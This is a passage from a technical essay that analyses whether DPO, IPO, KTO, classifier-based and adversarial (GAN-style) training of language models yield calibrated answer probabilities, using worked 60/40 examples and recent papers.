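Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the optimum of DPO without mentioning rewards. For any two responses,

π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × [P(y ≻ y′)/P(y′ ≻ y)]^(1/β),

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a judge prefers y to y′. The policy's odds equal the reference odds times the preference odds to the power 1/β.

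Suppose the judges in the running example know more than the prompt contains, as the writers did, and always prefer the right answer. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so the preference odds are 1.5. The table gives the policy's probability of A at the exact optimum for each of three reference models.

| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 60% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
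| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 77.1% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 61.9% | 90.7% |

From an even reference, β = 1 gives the calibrated 60%. Smaller values exaggerate the preference, as they do in self-play.

The middle column is more troubling, because the reference model there is already calibrated at 60% and DPO makes it worse at every finite β. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds, as Bayes' rule would combine a prior with new evidence. But the judges' 60/40 split reflects how often A is right on questions of this type, which the reference model has already learned. The same evidence is therefore counted twice, and the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. A larger β makes the error smaller.

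Self-play at β = 1 avoids this, because a policy that gives A too often produces evidence against A. DPO's judges compare one A with one B, and their choice doesn't depend on how often the model gives either. To lower the probability of A from the reference model's 90% to 60% at β = 1, the judges would have to prefer B in 86% of comparisons.

The outcome also depends on what the judges know. If they know only the odds and so prefer A every time, the preference odds are infinite, and the optimal policy always answers A, whatever β is. Judges who make mistakes can instead make the policy underconfident. If they pick the right answer in 75% of comparisons, A wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of them. With an even reference and β = 1, the policy then answers A 55% of the time instead of 60%.

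On questions of taste, it may be worth preserving the split among annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that training on a single reward amplifies the majority view. They propose a weighted set of reward functions, which they call pairwise calibrated if the weighted share that favours a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers would train one policy for each reward function and could answer each request with a policy chosen at random according to the weights. With a calibrated set, if 60% of annotators prefer response A and each policy fully follows its own reward, users would get A 60% of the time. These probabilities reflect what annotators prefer, which is not necessarily what is true.

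### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy no longer guarantee calibration. Suppose A is right 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and judges choose at random when both responses in a pair are wrong. A then beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 65%, while B beats C in 55%. The best-fitting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 45%, 30% and 25%. It is underconfident in A because the random choices pull the win rates toward 50%. With only two answers, one is always right, so judges never have to choose at random.

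The example also violates the Bradley–Terry model slightly. Because that model gives each response a single score, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. In the example, the product is 1.83, but the odds of A over C are 1.86. Wills and colleagues measure such violations with the "triangle-curl", which is how far the log-odds around a triangle of responses are from summing to zero. They prove that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly when the triangle-curl is zero, and they show that a larger model can reduce other errors but not this one. The problem can arise even when preferences aren't circular, as in the example, where the judges consistently rank A over B over C.

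The sigmoid that converts reward differences into preference probabilities may also be wrong. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong conversion can bias the rewards and misalign the policy. His methods treat the conversion as unknown, so the comparisons determine the rewards only up to scale. He fixes the scale by limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model. This makes sense for finding good responses, but for calibration it means that the limit the trainer chooses helps determine how confident the policy becomes.

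### Other losses on the same pairs

Even if DPO's loss is strictly proper for preferences, another strictly proper loss need not give the same policy. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write the losses of several methods as ℓ(t), where t is β times the difference between the two log density ratios in DPO's formula. DPO uses the logistic loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, uses the squared loss (t − 1)². SLiC, from Zhao and colleagues, uses the hinge loss plus a supervised term that Tang and colleagues leave aside.

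Let s be the share of judges who prefer A to B. The expected loss is s × ℓ(t) + (1 − s) × ℓ(−t), and its minimum is at a different t for each method:

- For the logistic loss, t = log[s/(1 − s)].
- For the squared loss, t = 2s − 1.
- For the hinge loss, t = 1 if s is between 50% and 100%. If all the judges prefer A, any t of at least 1 will do.

The policy's odds on A are the reference odds times exp(t/β). From an even reference with β = 1, this gives the following probabilities.

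| Share of judges who prefer A | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% or more |

As in self-play, the hinge loss shows only which answer more judges prefer. The squared loss gives the exact share, s = (1 + t)/2, at its minimum. The squared loss is four times the Brier score for the judges' choice, so IPO is as strictly proper for preferences as DPO. The two losses still give different policies from the same data because they use different formulas to connect the preference forecast to the policy.

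IPO's formula has an advantage when the judges are unanimous. Tang and colleagues note that the logistic loss then pushes t towards infinity, a failure of DPO that the IPO paper pointed out. IPO instead stops at t = 1, but this limit protects the policy only if β is fairly large. At β = 0.1, it still allows odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1.

We can also describe what IPO learns without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. With many responses, the reward it fits depends on how often each response beats one chosen at random from the data. This average win rate is well defined even if preferences are circular, but it isn't the probability that a response is right.

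When the policy is still close to the reference model, all smooth losses of this kind behave like a squared loss. Tang and colleagues show that DPO at a given β then resembles IPO at half that β. On the 60/40 question, IPO at β = 0.5 gives 59.9%, almost the same as DPO at β = 1. When the preference is 90%, IPO gives 83% and DPO gives 90%. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the methods gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model once each had a suitable β, so methods that perform similarly may still differ in confidence.

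Kim and colleagues generalise DPO in a method called Bregman preference optimisation. For each pair of responses, the method compares the odds that a judge prefers the rejected response with the odds implied by the policy and reference model. Any strictly convex, twice differentiable function defines a measure of the gap between these odds, and one such function gives DPO. They prove that all these measures have the same minimum if the model is flexible enough, and that trainers can compute the loss from ordinary preference pairs.

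In dialogue tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, versions of the method had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and higher entropy, meaning their responses were more varied. Earlier generalisations of DPO had improved one of these while worsening the other. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method won 55.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length.

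Higher entropy could mean that the policy keeps more of its uncertainty, but the theorem gives no reason to expect better calibration at the optimum. From an even reference at β = 0.1, every version of the loss is still minimized at 98.3% on the 60/40 question. The versions weight the training pairs differently, so they can reach different policies when training stops before the optimum. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing among them.

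### Learning from one response at a time

Some methods need only a rating of each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They are more literally classifiers than DPO is, and their optimal policies differ more than you would expect from their descriptions. To compare them on the 60/40 question, suppose the responses come from the reference model and raters approve a response exactly when it is correct. Let p⁺ be the distribution of approved responses and p⁻ the distribution of the rest.

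In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the policy to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. The classifier's logit is the reward, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], minus a shift set halfway between the two classes' average rewards. They prove that this loss is always greater than the DPO loss on the same pairs, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

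However, an upper bound can have its minimum at a different policy from the loss it bounds. If the shift has the right value, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β). Raters approve 60% of the A responses and 40% of the B responses, so the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is 1.5/(2/3) = 2.25 times as large for A as for B. From an even reference with β = 1, the policy gives A 69% of the time, where DPO would give it 60%. So the target isn't calibrated even in the case that suits DPO best. On general quality, Jung and colleagues found the method on a par with DPO on paired data, and the 2025 conference version also reports robust results on ratings of responses to real users' queries.

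**KTO.** Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation in *KTO* (2024). It uses the same two classes but takes the shape of its loss from prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses. Jung and colleagues write the loss as 1 − σ(r − z) for a thumbs-up and 1 − σ(z − r) for a thumbs-down, where r is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and z is a reference point. Each class can have its own weight.

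With equal weights and a fixed z, this is the linear score for the forecast "a rater will approve this response". That score is not proper, so KTO doesn't elicit even the approval rate correctly. At its optimum, the policy raises the probability of any response that raters approve more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest. On the 60/40 question, the optimal policy always answers A, for any β. Different weights move the threshold away from 50% but don't make the policy spread its probability across the answers.

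**Noise contrastive alignment.** *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) returns to noise-contrastive estimation. The two classes are responses from an ideal policy and responses from the reference model. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/α), where r is a given reward and α controls how strongly it counts. Nobody can sample from this policy, so the loss gives high-reward responses more weight. With β = 1, the optimum is the ideal policy.

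That target is calibrated only if exp(r/α) is proportional to the density ratio between the true answer distribution and the reference model. The main experiments used GPT-4's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, which don't measure that ratio.

The method also has a version for preference pairs. Its two classes are the preferred responses and all the responses in the pairs, and at β = 1 its optimum is the distribution of the preferred responses. Drawing two answers from the reference model and keeping the one the judge prefers gives the same distribution. The policy ends at 55% if it starts from an even reference, and at 65% if it starts from a calibrated one. Chen, He and colleagues insert a β into the practical loss, and at β = 0.1 a policy that starts from the even reference would end at about 84%.

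This version constrains the absolute probability of each response, whereas DPO constrains only relative probabilities. It prevented the drop in the probability of preferred responses that often occurs with DPO. It also raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning, coding and mathematics tests from 24.5% to 35.7%, compared with 25.5% for DPO. Those scores measure accuracy, not calibration.

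**Direct density ratio optimisation.** Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, aim directly for p⁺. Their classifier separates approved from unapproved responses, and they assume that the reference distribution is a mixture of the two:

π_ref = a × p⁺ + (1 − a) × p⁻,

where a is the share of responses that raters approve. This lets them convert the classifier's density ratio into a policy. They prove that the optimum is p⁺ and that the estimate approaches it as the data grow, without any model of how people choose.

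A policy that matches p⁺ is calibrated if each answer's share of the approved responses equals how often that answer is right. This holds when the reference samples A and B equally often, and the policy then gives A 60%. With a calibrated reference, 36% of the samples are A and right, and 16% are B and right. A then makes up 69% of the approved responses, so the evidence counts twice here too. The proof also assumes that a is the same for every prompt. If raters approve right answers, the reference model must therefore be equally accurate on easy and hard questions.

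The version that Higuchi and Suzuki trained has a different optimum. To prevent spikes in the gradient, they passed each example's loss through the log of a sigmoid, so the loss is no longer proper. If the true probability that a response belongs to the approved class is c, the altered loss is minimized at 3c − 1, cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from a reference model that is split evenly, the policy would go to 80% on the 60/40 question instead of 60%. They also add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would pull the policy part of the way back toward it.

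| Method | Classes | Optimal policy | A from an even reference | A from a calibrated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferred and rejected response in a pair | π_ref adjusted by preference odds^(1/β) | 60% | 69% |
| Binary classifier optimisation | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | ∝ π_ref × (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β) | 69% | 77% |
| KTO | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Everything on A | 100% | 100% |
| Noise contrastive alignment, paired version | Preferred responses and all responses | Distribution of preferred responses | 55% | 65% |
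| Direct density ratio optimisation, original loss | Approved and unapproved | p⁺ | 60% | 69% |

The percentages assume exact training, with β = 1 where the method has a β. All of the methods change the calibrated reference's probabilities.

### Was DPO ever meant to forecast?

This result is defensible given what Rafailov and colleagues wanted DPO to do, which was to select good behaviour from everything a model has learned. They give an example of why matching human text isn't enough. A model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Even on the 60/40 question, a policy that always says A is right more often than the calibrated policy, so it is better for a user who wants one answer and has no use for a confidence level.

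In the misconception example, sharpening improves calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose B is always correct, but 40% of judges share the popular mistake and prefer A, so B wins 60% of comparisons. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO at β = 0.1 produces a policy that gives B 98.3% of the time, close to the 100% of cases in which B is correct.

In a second type of question, B is right only 60% of the time and every judge knows the right answer. B again wins 60% of comparisons and DPO again gives it 98.3%, but here the policy is badly overconfident. If nothing in the prompts or responses distinguishes the two types, the preference data are identical, so no choice of β can make the policy calibrated on both. To tell them apart, a trainer would need information missing from the comparisons, such as a record of which answers were right.

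## What changes when a separate classifier scores the policy?

In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human responses from the policy's, and the policy receives a reward for responses that pass as human. The policy's own probabilities no longer define the classifier, so the policy can be badly wrong even when the classifier is perfect. If the discriminator stays fixed, the policy that maximizes reward gives the same response every time. Retraining the discriminator as the policy changes makes the target distribution optimal again, if the discriminator keeps estimating the density ratio accurately.

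### The two-player game

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. In a GAN, the separate classifier is called the discriminator, and here it outputs D(y), the probability that a human wrote response y. It trains with log loss on equal numbers of human and policy responses. The logit that minimizes this loss is again the log density ratio, log[p(y)/π(y)], which makes D(y) = p(y)/[p(y) + π(y)].

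Trainers can update an image generator by passing the discriminator's gradient back through every pixel. Text consists of discrete tokens, so no such gradient exists, and trainers use reinforcement learning instead. They sample responses from the policy, score them with the discriminator and raise the probability of those that score well. "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the same idea to agents that learn a task from an expert's actions.

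### A fixed discriminator rewards a single answer

Write r(y) for the reward that the discriminator gives response y. The policy's average reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y).

With r fixed, this is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the maximum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

Suppose the policy answers the 60/40 question with A and B equally often, and the reward is the discriminator's logit. The reward is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for A and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for B. A policy that gives A with probability q gets an average reward of −0.22 + 0.41q, which is highest at q = 1. If the policy starts at 90/10 instead, B has the higher logit, so always answering B gives the highest average reward. If the policy starts exactly at 60/40, both rewards are zero, so every q gives the same average and the reward doesn't keep the policy at the target. Rewarding D(y) instead of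 its logit doesn't help, because the order of the two answers stays the same.

A language model can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator, though the experiments that show this tracked response length, not confidence. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. When they froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

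In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the discriminator was frozen, while GPT-5.1's demonstrations averaged 532. The cause was visible because the discriminator was a logistic regression on eight named features. Its weights on length were positive, so longer responses tended to score as more expert-like. It eventually rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the demonstrations in most comparisons. When the discriminator was refitted regularly, length stayed near 648 tokens.

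### Retraining restores the target

If the discriminator is optimal for whatever policy it currently faces, the reward depends on the policy. With the logit as reward, the average becomes

Σ π(y) × log[p(y)/π(y)] = −KL(π, p).

The policy's expected score is no longer linear in its probabilities. It is zero when the policy matches the target and negative otherwise. On the 60/40 question, the expected score is −0.02 if the policy gives the 60% answer a probability of 50%, −0.23 at 90% and −0.51 at 100%.

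Other rewards lead to other measures of distance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) show in *Right in the Right Way* that the average of log(1 + p/π) corresponds to one of the two terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The square root of p/π corresponds to the Hellinger distance, and D itself corresponds to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Each measure is smallest only when the policy matches the target. They chose D because it stays between 0 and 1, which makes training less noisy.

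The policy's updates don't quite follow these divergences, because each update treats the discriminator as a constant. With D as the reward, the updates reduce KL(p, m) rather than the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, where m is the average of p and π. KL(p, m) is also minimized at the target, so the difference affects only the path the policy takes during training.

That equilibrium is harder to reach in training. Goodfellow notes that the convergence proof for GANs assumes updates made directly to the probabilities, where the problem is convex. Real updates change a network's parameters, and the two players may then oscillate. In the extreme case, where the policy reaches its optimum before each retraining of the classifier, it would answer the 60/40 question with always A, then always B, then always A again.

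Training the discriminator on older responses too can dampen such swings. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, fill half of each discriminator batch with responses from earlier versions of the student. They prove that a response's optimal score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the mixture that supplies the negatives. In their example, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%, so A scores log 16, or 2.77, higher than the other answer. If earlier students gave A half the time, the mixture reduces this gap to 2.01. At equal discriminator compute, including older responses raised win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points and cut the number of times the discriminator fell below chance from six to one.

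The mixture can bias the policy's calibration, because the reward stops favouring either answer when the mixture, rather than the policy, matches the target. If the old responses are split evenly on the 60/40 question, the current policy has to give A 70% of the time to bring the mixture to 60%. The bias disappears if the policy stops changing and the old responses come to have the same split as its current ones. Ma and colleagues keep only recent responses, which makes this happen sooner.

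### Penalties that keep some spread

A KL penalty can prevent collapse even with a frozen discriminator. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), as in RLHF. If the reward r is the exact logit and the negatives came from π_ref, this is the same optimum as in self-play fine-tuning. In that case, β = 1 gives the target and smaller values overshoot it.

Chi and colleagues set β to 0.001. With a frozen discriminator and an even reference, the optimal odds on A would be 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶ to one, so the penalty is far too weak to preserve any uncertainty. If the discriminator instead stays optimal throughout, the optimum is a weighted geometric average of the target and the reference model. At β = 0.001 it gives A 59.99% of the time, so the same penalty is harmless.

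An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, also prevents collapse, but it may not produce the right spread. If a frozen discriminator was trained against the 90/10 policy, and entropy and the logit have equal weight, the best policy gives A only 14% of the time. This is because the bonus favors an even split, regardless of the probabilities of the policy that supplied the negatives.

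### Why this is not a scoring rule

A scoring rule needs only the policy's forecast and the observed answer, so a developer can estimate any policy's cross-entropy from held-out human responses without another model. The adversarial reward requires the ratio p(y)/π(y). Since p(y) is unknown, a trained network has to estimate the ratio.

Training a policy against a better discriminator would still not be equivalent to training it with a scoring rule. Under a scoring rule, the expected penalty is the sum over y of p(y) times the penalty for y, so the difference between two policies' expected penalties is linear in p. Under KL(π, p), that difference contains log p(y), and no penalty computed from individual human answers can reproduce it.

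The discriminator's errors shift the policy's optimum. If its logit for A is consistently 0.3 too high relative to B, the policy settles at 67% for A on the 60/40 question. Irrelevant features can also cause larger errors. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's story length swung widely during training. They got steadier results with summaries of plot, style and tone, but a discriminator given only summaries can't correct anything they leave out.

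### When the policy cannot match the target

Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p, π), which averages over human responses. The game with the logit reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π, p), which averages over the policy's responses. Both have their minimum at the target if the policy can represent it, but otherwise they favour different approximations to it.

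Suppose a small policy can't distinguish two equally common types of question and has to give A the same probability on both. Humans answer A 99% of the time on one type and 60% on the other. Forward KL is lowest when the policy gives A the average, 79.5%, which is how often humans answer A overall. Reverse KL is lowest at 92.4%, the result of averaging the log-odds instead. If humans always answered A on the first type, forward KL would be lowest at 80% and reverse KL at 100%, because reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that humans never give.

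Here the cross-entropy optimum is calibrated overall, but the adversarial optimum is overconfident if the discriminator can distinguish the two types. If it can't, it compares only the pooled answers, and the game also settles at 79.5%.

Chi and colleagues show the same tendency in a toy experiment. The teacher's distribution over ten outcomes had several peaks, and the student could represent only one. Supervised training spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on one. They count this as an advantage, and it may well be one for the quality of a single response.

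One argument for reverse KL is that it heavily penalises a model for giving even a little probability to text that no human would write. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *MIXCE* that cross-entropy penalises this only weakly. Reverse KL is the average of −log p(y) over the policy's responses (reverse cross-entropy) minus the policy's entropy. Without the entropy term, the policy would always give the response most likely under p.

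Zhang and colleagues mix forward and reverse cross-entropy and leave out the entropy term, reasoning that the forward part already keeps the policy broad. People preferred the text from their fine-tuned GPT-2 models, and its diversity was closer to that of human text. But the mixture isn't a proper loss. With equal weights, it is minimized on the 60/40 question when the policy gives the more likely answer 69% instead of 60%.

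### The gradient that the game cannot supply

Adversarial training can follow the maximum-likelihood gradient, but only with a different reward from the one in the original GAN game. For a reward r, the average policy update is Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y). If r(y) = p(y)/π(y), where p is the data distribution, the π(y) factors cancel and leave Σ p(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. That reward is the exponential of the optimal discriminator's logit. In the original game the reward is log(1 + p/π), and Goodfellow concludes that no discriminator can make the game's gradient match maximum likelihood. His argument assumes an optimal discriminator, so training the discriminator better can't make the gradients match.

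The table gives the average push on the log-odds of A in the 60/40 question. The frozen discriminator was trained against an even policy, and the others are optimal for the current policy.

| Current probability of A | Frozen, logit reward | Retrained, logit reward | Retrained, original GAN reward | Retrained, reward D | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
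| 60% | 0.097 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.036 | −0.161 | −0.099 | −0.036 | −0.300 |
| 99% | 0.004 | −0.041 | −0.032 | −0.006 | −0.390 |

All the versions that retrain the classifier settle at the correct probabilities, but they do little to correct a policy that has nearly collapsed onto one answer. When the policy answers A 99% of the time, the corrective gradient from supervised fine-tuning is about 66 times as large as the one from using the classifier's output D as the reward. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of B whenever a human example contains B, however rarely the policy produces it, whereas adversarial training can reward B only when the policy samples it.

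The maximum-likelihood reward would restore the average push, but individual updates would be very noisy. When the policy gives B a probability of 1%, B earns a reward of 40 but appears in only about one of every hundred samples. Goodfellow attributes the corrected reward's poor performance in practice to this variance.

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In groups of eight, a policy at 99% gives eight identical answers to 92% of prompts, and these groups provide no training signal about B. Chi and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues, also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With only two possible answers, this keeps the sign of the gap between their rewards but removes its size, so the update doesn't shrink as the policy nears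 60%. Damani and colleagues leave the division out. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion of scores into updates as the main difficulty of the approach, although the "calibrating" in its subtitle refers to rewards and not to the model's confidence.

### Is the game worth playing for text?

The breakthrough in text generation came from large transformers trained with cross-entropy. Early text GANs, such as SeqGAN in 2017, had raised the possibility that adversarial training might do better, but most of them needed maximum-likelihood training first, and comparisons found that they gave up diversity for quality.

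*Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation. GANs are useful for images partly because they don't require the probability of an image, which often takes a lot of computation. A language model computes the probability of any text directly, so it can use what a discriminator has learned without adversarial training.

Their construction uses a function f(y) between 0 and 1 whose average is higher by a on the model's responses than on human ones. Multiplying the model's probabilities by exp(−a × f(y)) and rescaling them lowers the log loss by at least a²/2. For a 90/10 policy on the 60/40 question, the function that is 1 for A and 0 for B gives a = 0.3. The adjustment moves A from 90% to 87% and cuts the log loss from 0.984 to 0.899, more than the guaranteed 0.045. Repeating the adjustment brings A to 60%.

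They conclude that any difference a discriminator can detect can also be used to lower cross-entropy, as long as the model family is rich enough to represent the correction. They don't claim that likelihood is always the better objective. A model of fixed size may not be able to represent the correction, and then the choice between forward and reverse KL matters.

### What recent work measures

Adversarial training has returned as a second stage after cross-entropy training. Chi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student, trained this way, scored 52.1 with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 50.6 for the supervised student and 51.7 for the teacher. But its responses averaged 439 tokens, much further from the teacher's 329 than the supervised student's 319, so it matched the target distribution less well in length.

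Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations. Adversarial training reduced this distance by 69% on one dataset and 78% on another for Qwen2.5-3B, but by only 10% for Gemma 3-4B. When training started from a supervised model, the distance increased in the runs they report, even though the Qwen model's win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the policy has moved closer to the demonstrations.

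Damani and colleagues give the best evidence that a discriminator can preserve the spread of a model's outputs. They had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre and tone. Reinforcement learning against a judge of story quality produced the least varied stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Multiplying the judge's reward by the discriminator's score, D, kept the stories much more varied and closer to the human distribution. The win rate against human stories still rose from 2% to 22%. KL penalties of up to 0.01 preserved less of the human distribution than multiplying by D did. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the stories close to the human distribution. Supervised fine-tuning moved them further away because they fell into repetitive loops.

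These results concern the mix of styles across a test set of 200 prompts. A policy could match that mix and still write nearly the same story every time it received a given prompt. On factual questions, multiplying D by a reward for correctness also changes the optimal policy. With no KL penalty and an exact discriminator trained, as in the paper, only on correct responses, the policy would give the more likely answer to the 60/40 question 71% of the time. That is still overconfident, though less so than the 100% that the correctness reward alone would produce.

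*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests spread more directly for supervised fine-tuning. It compares collision probabilities, the chance that two responses are the same. For the 60/40 target, this is 52%. In every experiment, more target data moved the model's collision probability towards the target's. But a policy that gives A 40% of the time has the same collision probability as one that gives it 60% of the time, so even a perfect match doesn't show that the probabilities are on the right answers.

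## Why can calibration fail when the loss has the right optimum?

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum of a loss. With cross-entropy, a policy can still be calibrated when its loss is far from the minimum. A classifier-style loss with the same optimum protects calibration less well when training stops short of it. With real preference data, much of that protection disappears, and the loss may not have a minimum.

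### Calibration without a perfect policy

Nakkiran and colleagues turn calibration into a test of the loss. They group the questions by the policy's semantic confidence v. For each group, they choose a number t, multiply the probability of every response that gives the most common answer by eᵗ, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number t may depend on v but on nothing else about the question.

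If the most common answer is right on a share a of the group, this changes the expected cross-entropy by

log(1 − v + v × eᵗ) − a × t.

The loss is convex in t and has slope v − a at t = 0, so some value of t lowers it exactly when v and a differ. This proves the theorem that a policy is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its answers by confidence lowers its cross-entropy. For a policy with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best adjustment is t = −0.44, which lowers cross-entropy by 0.023 nats per question.

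The argument builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which proved the equivalent result for yes/no predictions. By this argument, a mediocre model can be calibrated because training only has to find one simple kind of improvement. If the wording of the 60/40 questions did contain a clue to the right answer, a policy that missed it and always gave A 60% would still be perfectly calibrated, even though its loss would be 0.673 nats when zero was possible.

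Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model is still close to calibrated if reweighting its probabilities could lower the loss only slightly. For cross-entropy, their result implies that if reweighting could lower the loss by at most g nats per question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most √(g/2). If g is 0.005, the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

The theorem itself is exact, but applying it to real models takes several assumptions:

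- The loss must be cross-entropy, or another proper loss, on the answers themselves.
- The loss must be low on the questions used to measure calibration, not just on the training examples. Questions about popular misconceptions may fail this condition, because they don't resemble a random sample of the training text.
- The reweighting must be easy for the model to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust its first token according to the answer it will eventually give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple if the model can tell, at each point in a response, how likely it is to end at its most common answer.
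- Training must find improvements that are easy to learn. This is a conjecture.

They tested the third condition with small add-on modules trained to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and three styles of response, calibration was better where the module predicted well. The worst cases were mostly those where the model reasoned step by step, and so couldn't predict its answer before reasoning.

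In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, logistic regression can't make the correction. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3, so the right probability is 50% in the overlap and 0% or 100% outside it. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its best fit is badly miscalibrated even though its loss is proper. It could predict 50% everywhere, which would be calibrated, but that has a higher loss.

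### The same test on a classifier loss

The unpaired noise-contrastive loss at β = 1 also has its optimum at the target distribution p. Raising log π(y) slightly lowers the loss on human responses at the rate p(y) × w(y) and raises the loss on samples from the reference model at the rate π(y) × w(y), where

w(y) = π_ref(y) / [π(y) + π_ref(y)].

The error signal at response y is therefore [p(y) − π(y)] × w(y). Under cross-entropy it is p(y) − π(y), so the classifier loss adds only the weight w(y). This weight is 1/2 where the policy and the reference model give y the same probability, and 1/10 where the policy gives it nine times the reference's probability. For an individual response, the loss thus corrects excess probability more weakly the further the policy has moved above the reference.

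But a policy can't change one probability alone, because they must add up to 1. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and rescales them. Raising the score of answer z changes log π(y) by −π(z) for every other answer y and by 1 − π(z) for z itself. The push on the score of z is therefore

[p(z) − π(z)] × w(z) − π(z) × Σ [p(y) − π(y)] × w(y).

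With two answers, the errors on A and B are equal and opposite, so the push on A simplifies to

[p(A) − π(A)] × [π(B) × w(A) + π(A) × w(B)].

The second bracket is the strength of the correction relative to cross-entropy. When the policy strongly favours A, this strength depends mainly on the weight for B.

| Policy's probability of A | Reference's probability of A | Weight on A alone | Correction relative to cross-entropy |
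|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

So a small weight on a dominant answer does little harm if the reference gave the other answer plenty of probability. The correction remains weak when the policy overproduces an answer but still gives it rarely, as in the last row, or when the policy is overconfident but less so than its reference. If the policy gives the dominant answer 90% and the reference gives it 99%, the policy already gives B ten times the reference's probability. The classifier therefore assigns a probability close to 1 that a response of B is human, and raising B further lowers the loss very little. Copying the current policy into the reference would bring the correction back up to half strength.

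When the correction is weaker, fixing a miscalibrated policy lowers the loss by less. Moving from 70% to the correct 60% lowers cross-entropy by 0.023 nats. The same move lowers the classifier loss by 0.012 nats with a reference at 50% and by 0.005 nats with a reference at 99%.

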